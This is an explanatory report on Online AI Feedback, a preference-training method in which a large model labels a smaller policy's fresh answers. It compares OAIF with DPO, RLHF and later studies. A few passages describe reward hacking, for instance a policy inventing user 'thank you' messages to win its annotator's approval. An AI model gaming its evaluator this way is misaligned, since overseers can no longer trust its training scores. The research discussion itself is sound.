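# Online AI Feedback (OAIF): direct preference alignment with a language model as live annotator

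## What problem was OAIF meant to solve?

Online AI Feedback (OAIF) is a method for training a language model on preferences that a second language model supplies during training. At each step, the model being trained writes two answers to a prompt, the second model picks the better one, and the training algorithm immediately updates the first model. Guo, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed OAIF in February 2024 in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They wanted to fix a problem with a family of simple training methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known. Those methods usually learn from answers that a different model wrote earlier, and Guo and colleagues thought this limited how well they worked.

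### Training on preferences

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At every position it gives each possible next token a probability, and multiplying these along an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model is therefore a probability distribution over all the answers it could give. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training a policy means moving probability from some answers to others, and most of what follows depends on which answers are used in training.

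Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step. People write example answers, and the model is trained to make those answers more probable. The resulting model, the SFT baseline, is the starting point for later training and also a fixed reference. Good examples are expensive to write, but people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Later training therefore uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as preferred.

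Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two stages. The first trains a reward model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a score $r(x,y)$. The common assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

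Training looks for the scores that make the recorded human choices most likely. In the second stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called PPO, shifts probability towards answers with high scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

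where the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT baseline $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate. RLHF made its name with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters.

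Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure as RLHF, but a language model supplies the preferences. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the idea in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where they asked a model which of two answers better satisfied a written principle. They used the model's labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared the two methods directly, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. On summarization, human raters preferred RLAIF to the SFT baseline 71% of the time and RLHF to the same baseline 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. By 2024, a language model was therefore a credible substitute for a human labeler, at least on tasks like summarization.

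### What DPO took out

RLHF is cumbersome. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that PPO adds a reward network and a value network (which estimates future reward), each possibly as large as the policy and usually kept in memory alongside it. Training is also slow because the policy has to generate new answers inside the training loop.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) eliminated the reward model algebraically. For any reward function, the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by an exponential of the answer's reward and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. We can therefore recover an answer's reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, from how much more likely the policy makes that answer than the reference model does. Both answers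 in a preference pair share a prompt, so that term cancels when we compare them. The probability of the human choice can then be written using only the policy and the reference model, and the policy can learn from preference pairs much as a classifier learns from labelled examples.

DPO is one of a group of related methods that includes IPO, which uses a different loss, and SLiC, which pushes the preferred answer's probability above the other's by a margin. Guo and colleagues call these methods "direct alignment from preferences", which this report shortens to "direct alignment methods". In their basic form, they don't need a reward model or reinforcement learning, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training.

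That last simplification causes a problem. RLHF keeps scoring new answers as the policy generates them, but DPO trains only on the answers already in the dataset, so the policy gets no feedback on what it would generate now.

### Online and on-policy

Guo and colleagues draw two distinctions that are easy to confuse. The first is between online and offline training, which differ in when the answers are judged. In online training, the current policy writes the answers and a person, a reward model or a language model judges them immediately, as in the second stage of RLHF. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers and judgements collected beforehand, as when a developer runs DPO on a public dataset of human comparisons.

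Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current version of the policy, and off-policy when they come from any other source. OAIF is on-policy because the current policy generates both answers in each pair at every training step. In one off-policy variant of SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues trained their own models on 64,000 human judgements of summaries that other models had written.

In practice, offline training is nearly always off-policy too, which is why people mix up the terms. But training can be online and partly off-policy if a developer mixes newly generated and newly judged pairs with stored ones. Guo and colleagues mention this possibility and add that hardly anyone did it at the time. A later survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separates the two distinctions in much the same way and bases its whole classification on who wrote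 the text.

### Two distribution shifts

An offline dataset can fail to match the policy for two reasons. The model that wrote the answers may differ from the SFT baseline, which creates a gap before training begins. The policy also changes with every update and moves away from that baseline, so even if the baseline wrote every answer in the dataset, those answers are off-policy after the first update.

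Suppose a dataset pairs a rambling summary with an inaccurate one, both from an older model. A newer policy that rarely rambles can learn from this pair which fault people mind more, but it learns nothing about its own faults or any it develops during training.

Rafailov and colleagues had noticed the initial gap between the data and the reference model. They recommended sampling answers from the reference model and having people label them, but accepted that most users would prefer to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset's answers is unavailable, they advised first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers. This brings the starting point closer to the data but does not address the later drift.

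To check that the mismatch is real, Guo and colleagues took a dataset of human preferences over texts from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. They treated GPT-2 Large as the policy, so the dataset's answers were on-policy. They then generated off-policy answers with PaLM 2-S, a newer Google model, and computed the log-probability of both kinds of answer under GPT-2 Large. The PaLM 2-S answers had clearly lower log-probabilities than GPT-2 Large's own answers, whether people had preferred or rejected the latter.

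The check shows that the shift exists, but not that it does any harm, since Guo and colleagues trained nothing in it. It also measures only the initial gap between two models from different companies and years, not how far a policy drifts in training. A smaller concern is that the log-probability of a whole answer falls with every token added, and they report no correction for length.

The SLiC-HF experiments give more direct but mixed evidence on whether off-policy data does harm. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on other models' summaries, the policy's own summaries kept getting longer. Training was stable when they instead used samples from their SFT baseline, ranked by a separate model. They suspected that the other models' summaries caused the instability. Yet at its best checkpoint, the direct variant beat human-written reference summaries 82.9% of the time, against 82.4% for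 the variant trained on the baseline's own samples labelled by a reward model. The figure rose to 86.2% when the labels came from a model that compares summaries in pairs, though that same model was also the judge. Off-policy data seems to have reduced stability here more than measured quality, and the choice of labeller made at least as much difference as the source of the summaries.

### Reward models go out of date too

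Bringing back the reward model to label fresh answers would leave a similar problem, because the reward model also learns from a fixed set of answers, typically ones from the SFT baseline, and then has to score a policy that is moving away from them. Lee and colleagues call such a model "stale". Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model addresses this. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle can be repeated indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons came from supervised policies.

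*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a reward model fitted to the SFT baseline's answers is an inconsistent estimate once the policy has changed, meaning that it need not approach the right values however large the dataset grows. The paper proposes retraining the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to old answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still lists the mismatch between old data and the current policy as a standard cause of over-optimization, where the policy's score rises but its answers get no better.

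*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a stale reward model matters, five years before OAIF. It compared a reward model trained once with one retrained 19 times during the run on fresh human labels. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time. For continuing a passage in a given style, fresh labels made almost no difference. Labelers split evenly on positive sentiment and 52% to 48% on vivid description.

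That second result complicates the GPT-2 check. Ziegler and colleagues used a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters, and Guo and colleagues drew their dataset from the same kind of task, stylistic continuation. A task can evidently show a measurable shift and still gain little from fresh labels. The comparison is inexact because, in the 2019 work, the fresh labels went into a reward model and the shift was between two stages of one policy. Still, it suggests that the damage depends on the task and that simpler tasks may be unaffected.

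### The gap OAIF was meant to fill

Guo and colleagues grant that one could keep retraining the reward model alongside the policy, but object that this would greatly complicate training and add to its cost. Their alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model for the preference and skip the reward model. They compare OAIF with earlier direct alignment methods on three properties:

| Method | No reward model needed | On-policy generation | Online feedback |
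|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Yes | No | No |
| Offline IPO | Yes | No | No |
| Offline SLiC | Yes | No | No |
| RSO | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iterative DPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| OAIF | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only OAIF has all three. If anything, the table overstates how close OAIF's nearest rivals come. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces RSO and describes it as an offline approach. RSO draws 64 candidate answers per prompt from the SFT baseline and filters them with a reward model, so that the remaining answers resemble what an ideal policy would write. The policy then trains on pairs of these answers. They never come from the current policy, so RSO is off-policy by the definitions in Guo and colleagues' own appendix.

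Iterative DPO is closer to OAIF. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model with DPO on human preferences, had it write four new answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They then trained again from the SFT baseline on both the old and new pairs. The win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 50.2% to 53.6%, but the second round also added prompts, so the fresher answers may not account for the whole gain. This procedure updated the data only once, whereas OAIF updates it at every step.

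The first column also needs a caveat. OAIF doesn't train a reward model, but it does have to run an annotator, often one much larger than the policy, and the annotator can also be wrong about unfamiliar answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists distribution shift in the AI judge among the problems that RLAIF inherits from RLHF. The table also leaves out methods that use reinforcement learning, including Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF, which would have a "yes" in every column. In direct RLAIF, a language model scores the policy's answers as they are generated, without a separate reward model. In OAIF, the language model instead chooses between two answers, and that choice is used in a loss like DPO's.

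## How does one step of OAIF training work?

An OAIF run starts from a set of prompts, an SFT baseline, an annotator and a direct alignment loss such as DPO's. Guo and colleagues then repeat a short loop:

1. Draw a prompt $x$ from the set.
2. Sample two answers to it, independently, from the current policy.
3. Ask the annotator which answer is better. Call the winner $y^+$ and the loser $y^-$.
4. Compute the loss on this pair and adjust the policy's parameters slightly to reduce it.

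The next step samples from the updated policy. OAIF uses each pair for one update and then discards it, whereas offline training can reuse a pair many times.

In the main experiments, the policy was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 and the annotator was the large version, PaLM 2-L. The prompts came from three existing preference datasets: TL;DR, which asks for summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dialogues. OAIF used only the prompts, not the answers or human labels that came with them. Each step averaged the gradients from 128 prompts.

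Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A value of 1 follows the policy's own probabilities, and values near 0 nearly always give the most likely token. Some randomness is essential because the policy can't learn anything from two identical answers. A temperature of 0.9 slightly favours likely tokens, so if the loss uses the policy's unscaled probabilities, as is usual, the training is very slightly off-policy.

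### How the annotator chooses

The annotator receives a prompt with instructions, the original text and the two answers, numbered 1 and 2. For TL;DR, the instructions define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and specify that the reply should be "1" or "2". Guo and colleagues take the probabilities the annotator gives to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one, so the annotator doesn't have to write any text.

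Language models tend to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt, which Lee and colleagues had observed in their work on RLAIF. OAIF therefore scores every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averages:

$$s(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{“1”} \mid y_1 \text{ shown first}) + P(\text{“2”} \mid y_1 \text{ shown second})\Big]$$

Suppose the annotator gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, so $y_1$ wins. If the second probability were 0.20 instead, the average would be 0.45 and $y_2$ would win, even though the first ordering alone favors $y_1$.

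The loss then uses only which response won. Scores of 0.60 and 0.95 lead to the same update, so OAIF discards the annotator's confidence, which methods based on scalar scores can keep.

Guo and colleagues found that the annotator, PaLM 2-L, agreed with human labels 73.23% of the time on TL;DR, 69.11% on Helpfulness and 69.83% on Harmlessness, where guessing would give about 50%. They do not report how often two people agree on the same pairs, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining roughly 30% is error and how much is ordinary disagreement.

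Random annotator mistakes partly cancel over thousands of pairs and mostly slow learning down, but the policy will learn a consistent bias. The agreement figures also describe answers in the datasets, not the pairs the annotator labels during OAIF. Two samples from one policy may be closer in quality than two answers from a dataset, and so harder to rank. Guo and colleagues raise a related concern that larger policies produce better answers, which are harder to tell apart.

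### Three losses and one margin

All three losses in the experiments depend on a single number, the log-ratio margin:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The quantity $h$ measures how much the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the SFT baseline. Suppose the baseline gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −55, and the policy gives them −56 and −61. The preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 4 and the rejected one's has fallen by 6, so $h = 4 + 6 = 10$. If each answer is 50 tokens long, its log-probability has shifted by roughly 0.1 per token.

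At the start of training the policy and the baseline are identical, so $h = 0$ for every pair. The table shows each loss at $h = 0$ and $h = 10$, with the value of $\beta$ that Guo and colleagues chose for that loss. The slope is the rate at which the loss changes with $h$. The update raises $h$ when the slope is negative and lowers $h$ when the slope is positive.

| Loss | Formula | $\beta$ | Loss at $h=0$ | Loss at $h=10$ | Slope at $h=0$ | Slope at $h=10$ |
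|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$ | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.313 | −0.050 | −0.027 |
| IPO | $\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | 1.0 | 0.25 | 90.25 | −1 | +19 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-\beta h)$ | 0.002 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

DPO always pushes the margin $h$ up, but the push weakens as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push falls to half its initial strength at about $h = 11$. Pairs that the policy already ranks as the annotator does therefore affect the update less than pairs it ranks the other way.

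IPO's loss is lowest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$, which is 0.5 here. At that value, the preferred answer is only about 1.65 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was under the baseline. At $h = 10$ the policy is far above this target, so IPO pushes $h$ strongly back down.

The slope of the SLiC loss with respect to the margin $h$ is constant until $\beta h$ reaches 1. With $\beta = 0.002$, this happens at a margin of 500, which is enormous for short answers. Below that margin, the baseline has no influence on the gradient. The update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with equal weight, which is the basic policy-gradient rule of reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. At this setting, the SLiC loss therefore does almost nothing to keep the policy near the baseline, and only the small learning rate and the length of the run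 limit how far the policy moves.

The slopes differ greatly in size, but this matters less than it seems to because Guo and colleagues used the Adafactor optimizer, which rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. The losses differ mainly in how they weight one pair against another, and in whether the slope ever reaches zero or changes sign.

None of the losses requires the preferred answer to become more likely in absolute terms. If its log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 12, $h$ is still 10. The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly bad ones. OAIF can correct this, because the policy will start to produce those answers and the annotator can then reject them.

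### The part of the gradient that OAIF leaves out

The policy's parameters affect the loss through the probabilities inside $h$ and through which answers the policy samples. The gradient in OAIF accounts only for the first effect. Guo and colleagues describe this as placing a "stop-gradient" on the sampling and annotation steps, so the update treats the two answers and their labels as fixed data.

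If we take the average loss over the policy's own answers as the objective, the full gradient has two terms. Write $\ell$ for the loss on one pair. The average weights each pair by its probability under the policy, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell\,\big]}_{\text{kept by OAIF}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]}_{\text{omitted by OAIF}}$$

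The second part is called a score-function term. Following it would make both answers in a pair less likely in proportion to the pair's loss, steering the policy away from high-loss pairs and towards low-loss ones.

At the first step, omitting the second term has no effect on the average gradient, because every pair has the same loss and a constant loss makes that term average to zero. Later, the omitted term can be substantial. Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with $h = -10$ has a loss of 1.313 and a pair with $h = 10$ has a loss of 0.313, a difference of 1. By comparison, the kept term multiplies its gradients by at most 0.1. Once the margins have spread out, OAIF therefore does not closely approximate minimizing the average loss over its own samples.

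Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue in *SAIL* for including the gradient term that OAIF omits. In online training the reward and the policy depend on each other, and they use DPO's link between the two to reduce this to a single objective whose gradient has both terms. They think the extra term improves exploration because it encourages the policy to produce two answers that are as different as possible. But a policy can also lower its average loss by pairing a good answer with a bad one, since such pairs are easy to rank, and a user who gets a single answer would not want the bad one.

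In their best runs with fresh answers, Ding and colleagues used those answers for about 30% of the training mix and multiplied the extra gradient term by only 0.2 or 0.3. In the variant where the policy labels its own pairs, multipliers above 0.4 could make training unstable. With Meta's Llama-3 8B, the variant that uses a reward model as labeller beat the dataset's preferred answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 39.1% for offline DPO. Offline DPO lacks both the fresh answers and the extra term, so this comparison can't show which of them helped.

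Another problem is that the code in the paper's appendix divides the extra term by the answer's log-probability, which is negative and often large in magnitude. This shrinks the term and reverses its sign, so the update makes both answers more likely instead of less. If the experiments ran this code, they did not test the gradient in the paper's equations.

Later work has mostly built on SAIL's objective without testing the omitted term separately. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term as a "correction for policy-induced sampling" and extends the method from pairs to ranked lists. Its experiments vary the list length and the protection against wrong rankings, but never remove the correction.

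Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, examine whether training on SAIL's objective reliably reaches the best policy. For a simplified class of policies, they can guarantee that the objective is well-shaped only close to the starting model, so they add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Their analysis includes the score-function term, but their printed algorithm omits it, as OAIF does, and differentiates only the loss on the sampled batch and the penalty. On Llama-3 8B, offline DPO won 22% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, SAIL won 23%, and SAIL with the penalty won 34%. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came from the penalty, and plain SAIL's advantage was far smaller than Ding and colleagues had found with the same base model and dataset.

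Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, also keep the sampling term, and they account for errors by the labeller. If its preference probabilities may be off by up to $\rho$, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus $\rho\beta$ times the average absolute value of $h$. The added term penalizes large margins in either direction, a natural precaution when the annotator disagrees with people on three pairs in ten. They prove that training approaches a point where the objective is nearly flat, but that point is not necessarily the best one.

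Their only experiment used a tiny policy that chooses among 12 fixed answers. The penalty cut the average size of $h$ from 0.4928 to 0.0025 and left a loss of 0.6931, which is the DPO loss at $h = 0$. The robust policy was safe from labelling errors largely because it had barely moved from the baseline. It is still unknown whether OAIF would gain anything from the full gradient.

### Changing the annotator's instructions

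A developer using OAIF can change what counts as a good answer by editing the annotator's prompt and training the policy again, whereas RLHF requires collecting new labels and retraining the reward model.

Guo and colleagues tested this with answer length. They had already trained an online DPO model for helpfulness, and they trained two more with the same set-up but different annotator prompts. The "short" prompt adds that when two answers are of similar quality, "the shorter one should always be preferred". The "very short" prompt makes brevity part of the main criterion, so the annotator must choose the most helpful, honest and shortest response.

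| Model | Average length (tokens) | Human quality score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 | 3.72 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 | 3.26 |
| SFT baseline | – | 3.19 |

Responses became shorter when the annotator's prompt asked for short answers, and shorter still when it asked for very short ones, but their quality fell sharply. The helpful model scored 0.89 above the baseline, the short one 0.53 and the very short one only 0.07, so the strictest prompt removed nearly all of the benefit of training. Part of this drop may come from how quality was measured, since a rater judging general quality may reward detail that the annotator's prompt discouraged. Win rates from Gemini Pro, the judge in the automatic evaluation, also fell, and its prompt did not ask for short answers.

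The same control had earlier fixed a fault that nobody had planned for. In initial experiments on Helpfulness, the policy began to continue the conversation by adding a message in which the user thanked the assistant, presumably because the annotator favoured the invented thanks. Guo and colleagues added a sentence telling the annotator to treat such answers as unhelpful, and the behaviour stopped. A policy can easily exploit an annotator in this way, but the repair can be simple once someone notices.

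Length and invented messages are easy to specify and check. Guo and colleagues suggest that prompts could also steer a policy towards qualities such as impartiality, but they did not try it. An annotator may be much less reliable at recognizing the more impartial of two answers than the shorter one.

### What the annotation costs

Guo and colleagues saw the policy's behaviour change after about 2,000 steps. At 128 prompts per step, that is 256,000 prompts, counting repeats. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the annotator scores each pair twice, once in each order. By our arithmetic, that makes about 512,000 answers and the same number of scorings. The longest TL;DR runs lasted 12,000 steps, or about 3.1 million scorings by the same calculation.

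Scoring a pair of answers takes relatively little computation, because the annotator only processes the text and produces probabilities for one token. But every update has to wait for the policy to generate its answers and for the annotator to compare them, a delay that offline DPO avoids. Guo and colleagues give no figures for computing time or cost.

Guo and colleagues considered replacing the AI annotator with real users, which would let a model adapt to one person, but no individual could compare the 256,000 pairs of answers used in training.

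## Does OAIF beat offline DPO, and are fresh samples the reason?

In the original experiments, OAIF beat offline training by a wide margin with all three losses. The reason is harder to identify because Guo and colleagues changed two things at once. Online DPO trained on fresh answers labelled by a large language model, whereas offline DPO trained on a fixed set of answers labelled by humans. Most later studies that used the same source of labels for both methods still found an advantage for fresh answers, but its size varied greatly, and in one study it disappeared.

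### The original comparison

OAIF and offline DPO started from the same SFT baseline and used the same batch size and learning rate. Offline DPO trained on the answers and human labels in TL;DR, Helpfulness and Harmlessness, the datasets that supplied OAIF's prompts.

Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro to judge progress, rather than the annotator PaLM 2-L, to reduce the risk of giving a policy high scores for exploiting its annotator's quirks. Gemini Pro agreed with human labels about 70% of the time, almost exactly as often as PaLM 2-L did. For the main results, three human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 and picked the best answer.

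| Task | Loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| TL;DR | IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR | SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

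Guo and colleagues do not report how many prompts the raters saw, but the percentages suggest there were few. The first row matches 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91 comparisons, and the Harmlessness, IPO and SLiC rows fit totals of 78, 54 and 63. These counts are our inference, and multiples of them would fit equally well. Even with only 91 comparisons, 58 wins to 7 losses is very unlikely to be chance, but the 64% win rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points.

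On TL;DR, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT baseline fell sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after step 4,000. The pattern was the same with PaLM 2-L as the judge. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. By step 3,500, offline DPO had drawn 448,000 pairs from a fixed dataset, so it had presumably seen the same pairs several times.

This decline doesn't explain the human ratings, because Guo and colleagues chose the best model from each method, using win rates judged by Gemini Pro and their own inspection. Online DPO therefore beat the best offline DPO model, although it needed thousands of training steps to overtake offline DPO.

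OAIF also produced much longer answers, which both people and language models tend to prefer. To check for this, Guo and colleagues sorted the TL;DR summaries into six groups by length and found that online DPO scored higher than offline DPO at the same length. They report no such check for the other two tasks.

### Fresh answers or better labels?

Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with smaller annotators, keeping the policy the same. Gemini Pro judged the results:

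| Annotator | Online DPO's win rate against the SFT baseline | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.31% | 35.80% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% |

All three online DPO policies trained on equally fresh answers, but only the one with the largest annotator (L) beat offline DPO. Human raters scored the policy with the smallest annotator (XS) 3.41, roughly level with offline DPO's 3.46. Online DPO had scored 3.95 with the L annotator, so switching to XS removed its whole advantage.

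Fresh answers are therefore not enough on their own, but they may still help. PaLM 2-XS is probably a worse labeller than the people who labelled the dataset, so fresh answers may have made up for its poorer labels.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. On Helpfulness, Guo and colleagues trained a larger policy, PaLM 2-S, with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as annotator. This policy beat one trained by offline DPO on human labels in 59.44% of comparisons, and in 89.26% when PaLM 2-L was the annotator. Unless PaLM 2-XS labels better than people do, something other than label quality must have helped. However, Gemini Pro judged these answers using almost the same instructions as the annotator, which may favour policies trained on AI labels.

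Running offline DPO on the offline pairs, relabeled by PaLM 2-L, would have separated the two explanations. The closer the resulting policy came to online DPO, the more of the gain would be due to the labels rather than the fresh answers. Guo and colleagues report no such run, so their experiments cannot support their conclusion that offline, off-policy data is what limits DPO.

### Giving both methods the same preferences

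In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Daniel Guo and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment without this problem. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human labels and treated its choices as the truth. They then used it to relabel the original dataset and trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a much smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label fresh answers.

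The online policy therefore had no extra information about preferences. If anything, its labels were worse, because they came from an imperfect copy of the golden model. Both policies were trained with the IPO loss, and the golden model judged the results.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT baseline, because a policy that moves further from it has more room both to improve and to over-optimize. Online training generally did better at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness but smaller for harmlessness and for Chat Arena, a dataset of user votes between chatbots. Poor tuning of the offline policy is unlikely to explain the difference, because they tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for it but only one configuration for the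 online policy.

Tang and colleagues then asked why fresh data helps. An online run produces more varied answers than a fixed dataset contains, and the policy trains on each answer while still likely to write it. To separate these two effects, they saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. The policy trained on the shuffled pairs was hardly better than one trained on the ordinary offline dataset. Because the answers and labels were the same as in the online run, the order must have made the difference.

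There were exceptions:

- On Chat Arena, shuffled data came close to matching online training.
- With a loss that only imitates the better answer in each pair, shuffled data matched online training.
- With policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of three tasks. The gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed more slowly.

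For larger policies, then, data variety may matter more and timing less. Light shuffling did no harm at any point, so answers can be slightly out of date.

Tang and colleagues also built an offline dataset from the answers of a fully trained online policy, with labels from the golden model. Training the SFT baseline on these much better answers barely improved it. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT baseline or something close to it. A policy seems to learn most from comparisons between answers it might give.

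The probabilities that the policies assign to answers suggest why. Offline policies learned to rank the dataset's pairs correctly 60–70% of the time, while online policies ranked them no better than chance but wrote better answers. Offline training often achieved its accuracy by lowering the probability of both answers in a pair and lowering the rejected one's more. Fresh answers can correct this weakness of these losses.

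### How fresh do the answers need to be?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the answers is updated to match the policy. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on ordinary user requests and on mathematics. For the user requests, the same reward model labelled the answers in every run. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a known solution. The offline runs used answers from the starting model, so they matched the policy when training began.

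| How often the answer-writing model is updated | AlpacaEval (win rate) | Arena-Hard (score) | Math500 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.3% | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| Never (offline) | 53.2% | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | – | – | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7% | 58.5 | – |
| Every step (online) | 83.1% | 62.8 | 58.7% |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers to open-ended requests. The figures above used GPT-4 as the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, the AlpacaEval win rates were lower, at 38.3% for offline training and 60.1% for online training, but the gap remained large.

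The mathematics result is smaller but easier to interpret. A program that checks final answers stays reliable as the policy changes, and its scores don't depend on length. The reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores, and answers to user requests grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues used a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length and chose checkpoints using length-adjusted rewards, but they acknowledge that the policy may still have exploited the reward model. The 30-point gain on AlpacaEval may therefore overstate the benefit of fresh answers.

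Updating the answer-writing model every 10 steps worked about as well as updating it every step. Updating it every 100 steps also worked on mathematics, but made training too unstable on user requests. Together with the light-shuffling result, this suggests that OAIF does not need answers from the latest policy. A developer could generate and label a batch of answers in parallel, which would reduce the waiting in OAIF's step-by-step loop.

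### A theory of why fresh answers help

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the advantage of online learning to coverage, which is how well the answers a policy samples represent those the ideal policy would give. If the starting policy rarely writes the kind of answer the ideal policy favours, most of its pairs carry little information about what to aim for. Offline training keeps the coverage it started with, but an online policy's coverage improves as it learns, so each new batch is more informative than the last.

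Kim and colleagues turn this into a comparison of how many labelled pairs each method needs. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, $R$ limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting one, and $C$ measures how poor the initial coverage can be. In bad cases $C$ grows exponentially with $R$. With $R = 7$, $C = 1{,}100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the offline formula gives 110,000 pairs and the online one about 4,900. Poor initial coverage increases the number of pairs both methods need, but the increase is far larger for the offline learner as the acceptable error shrinks.

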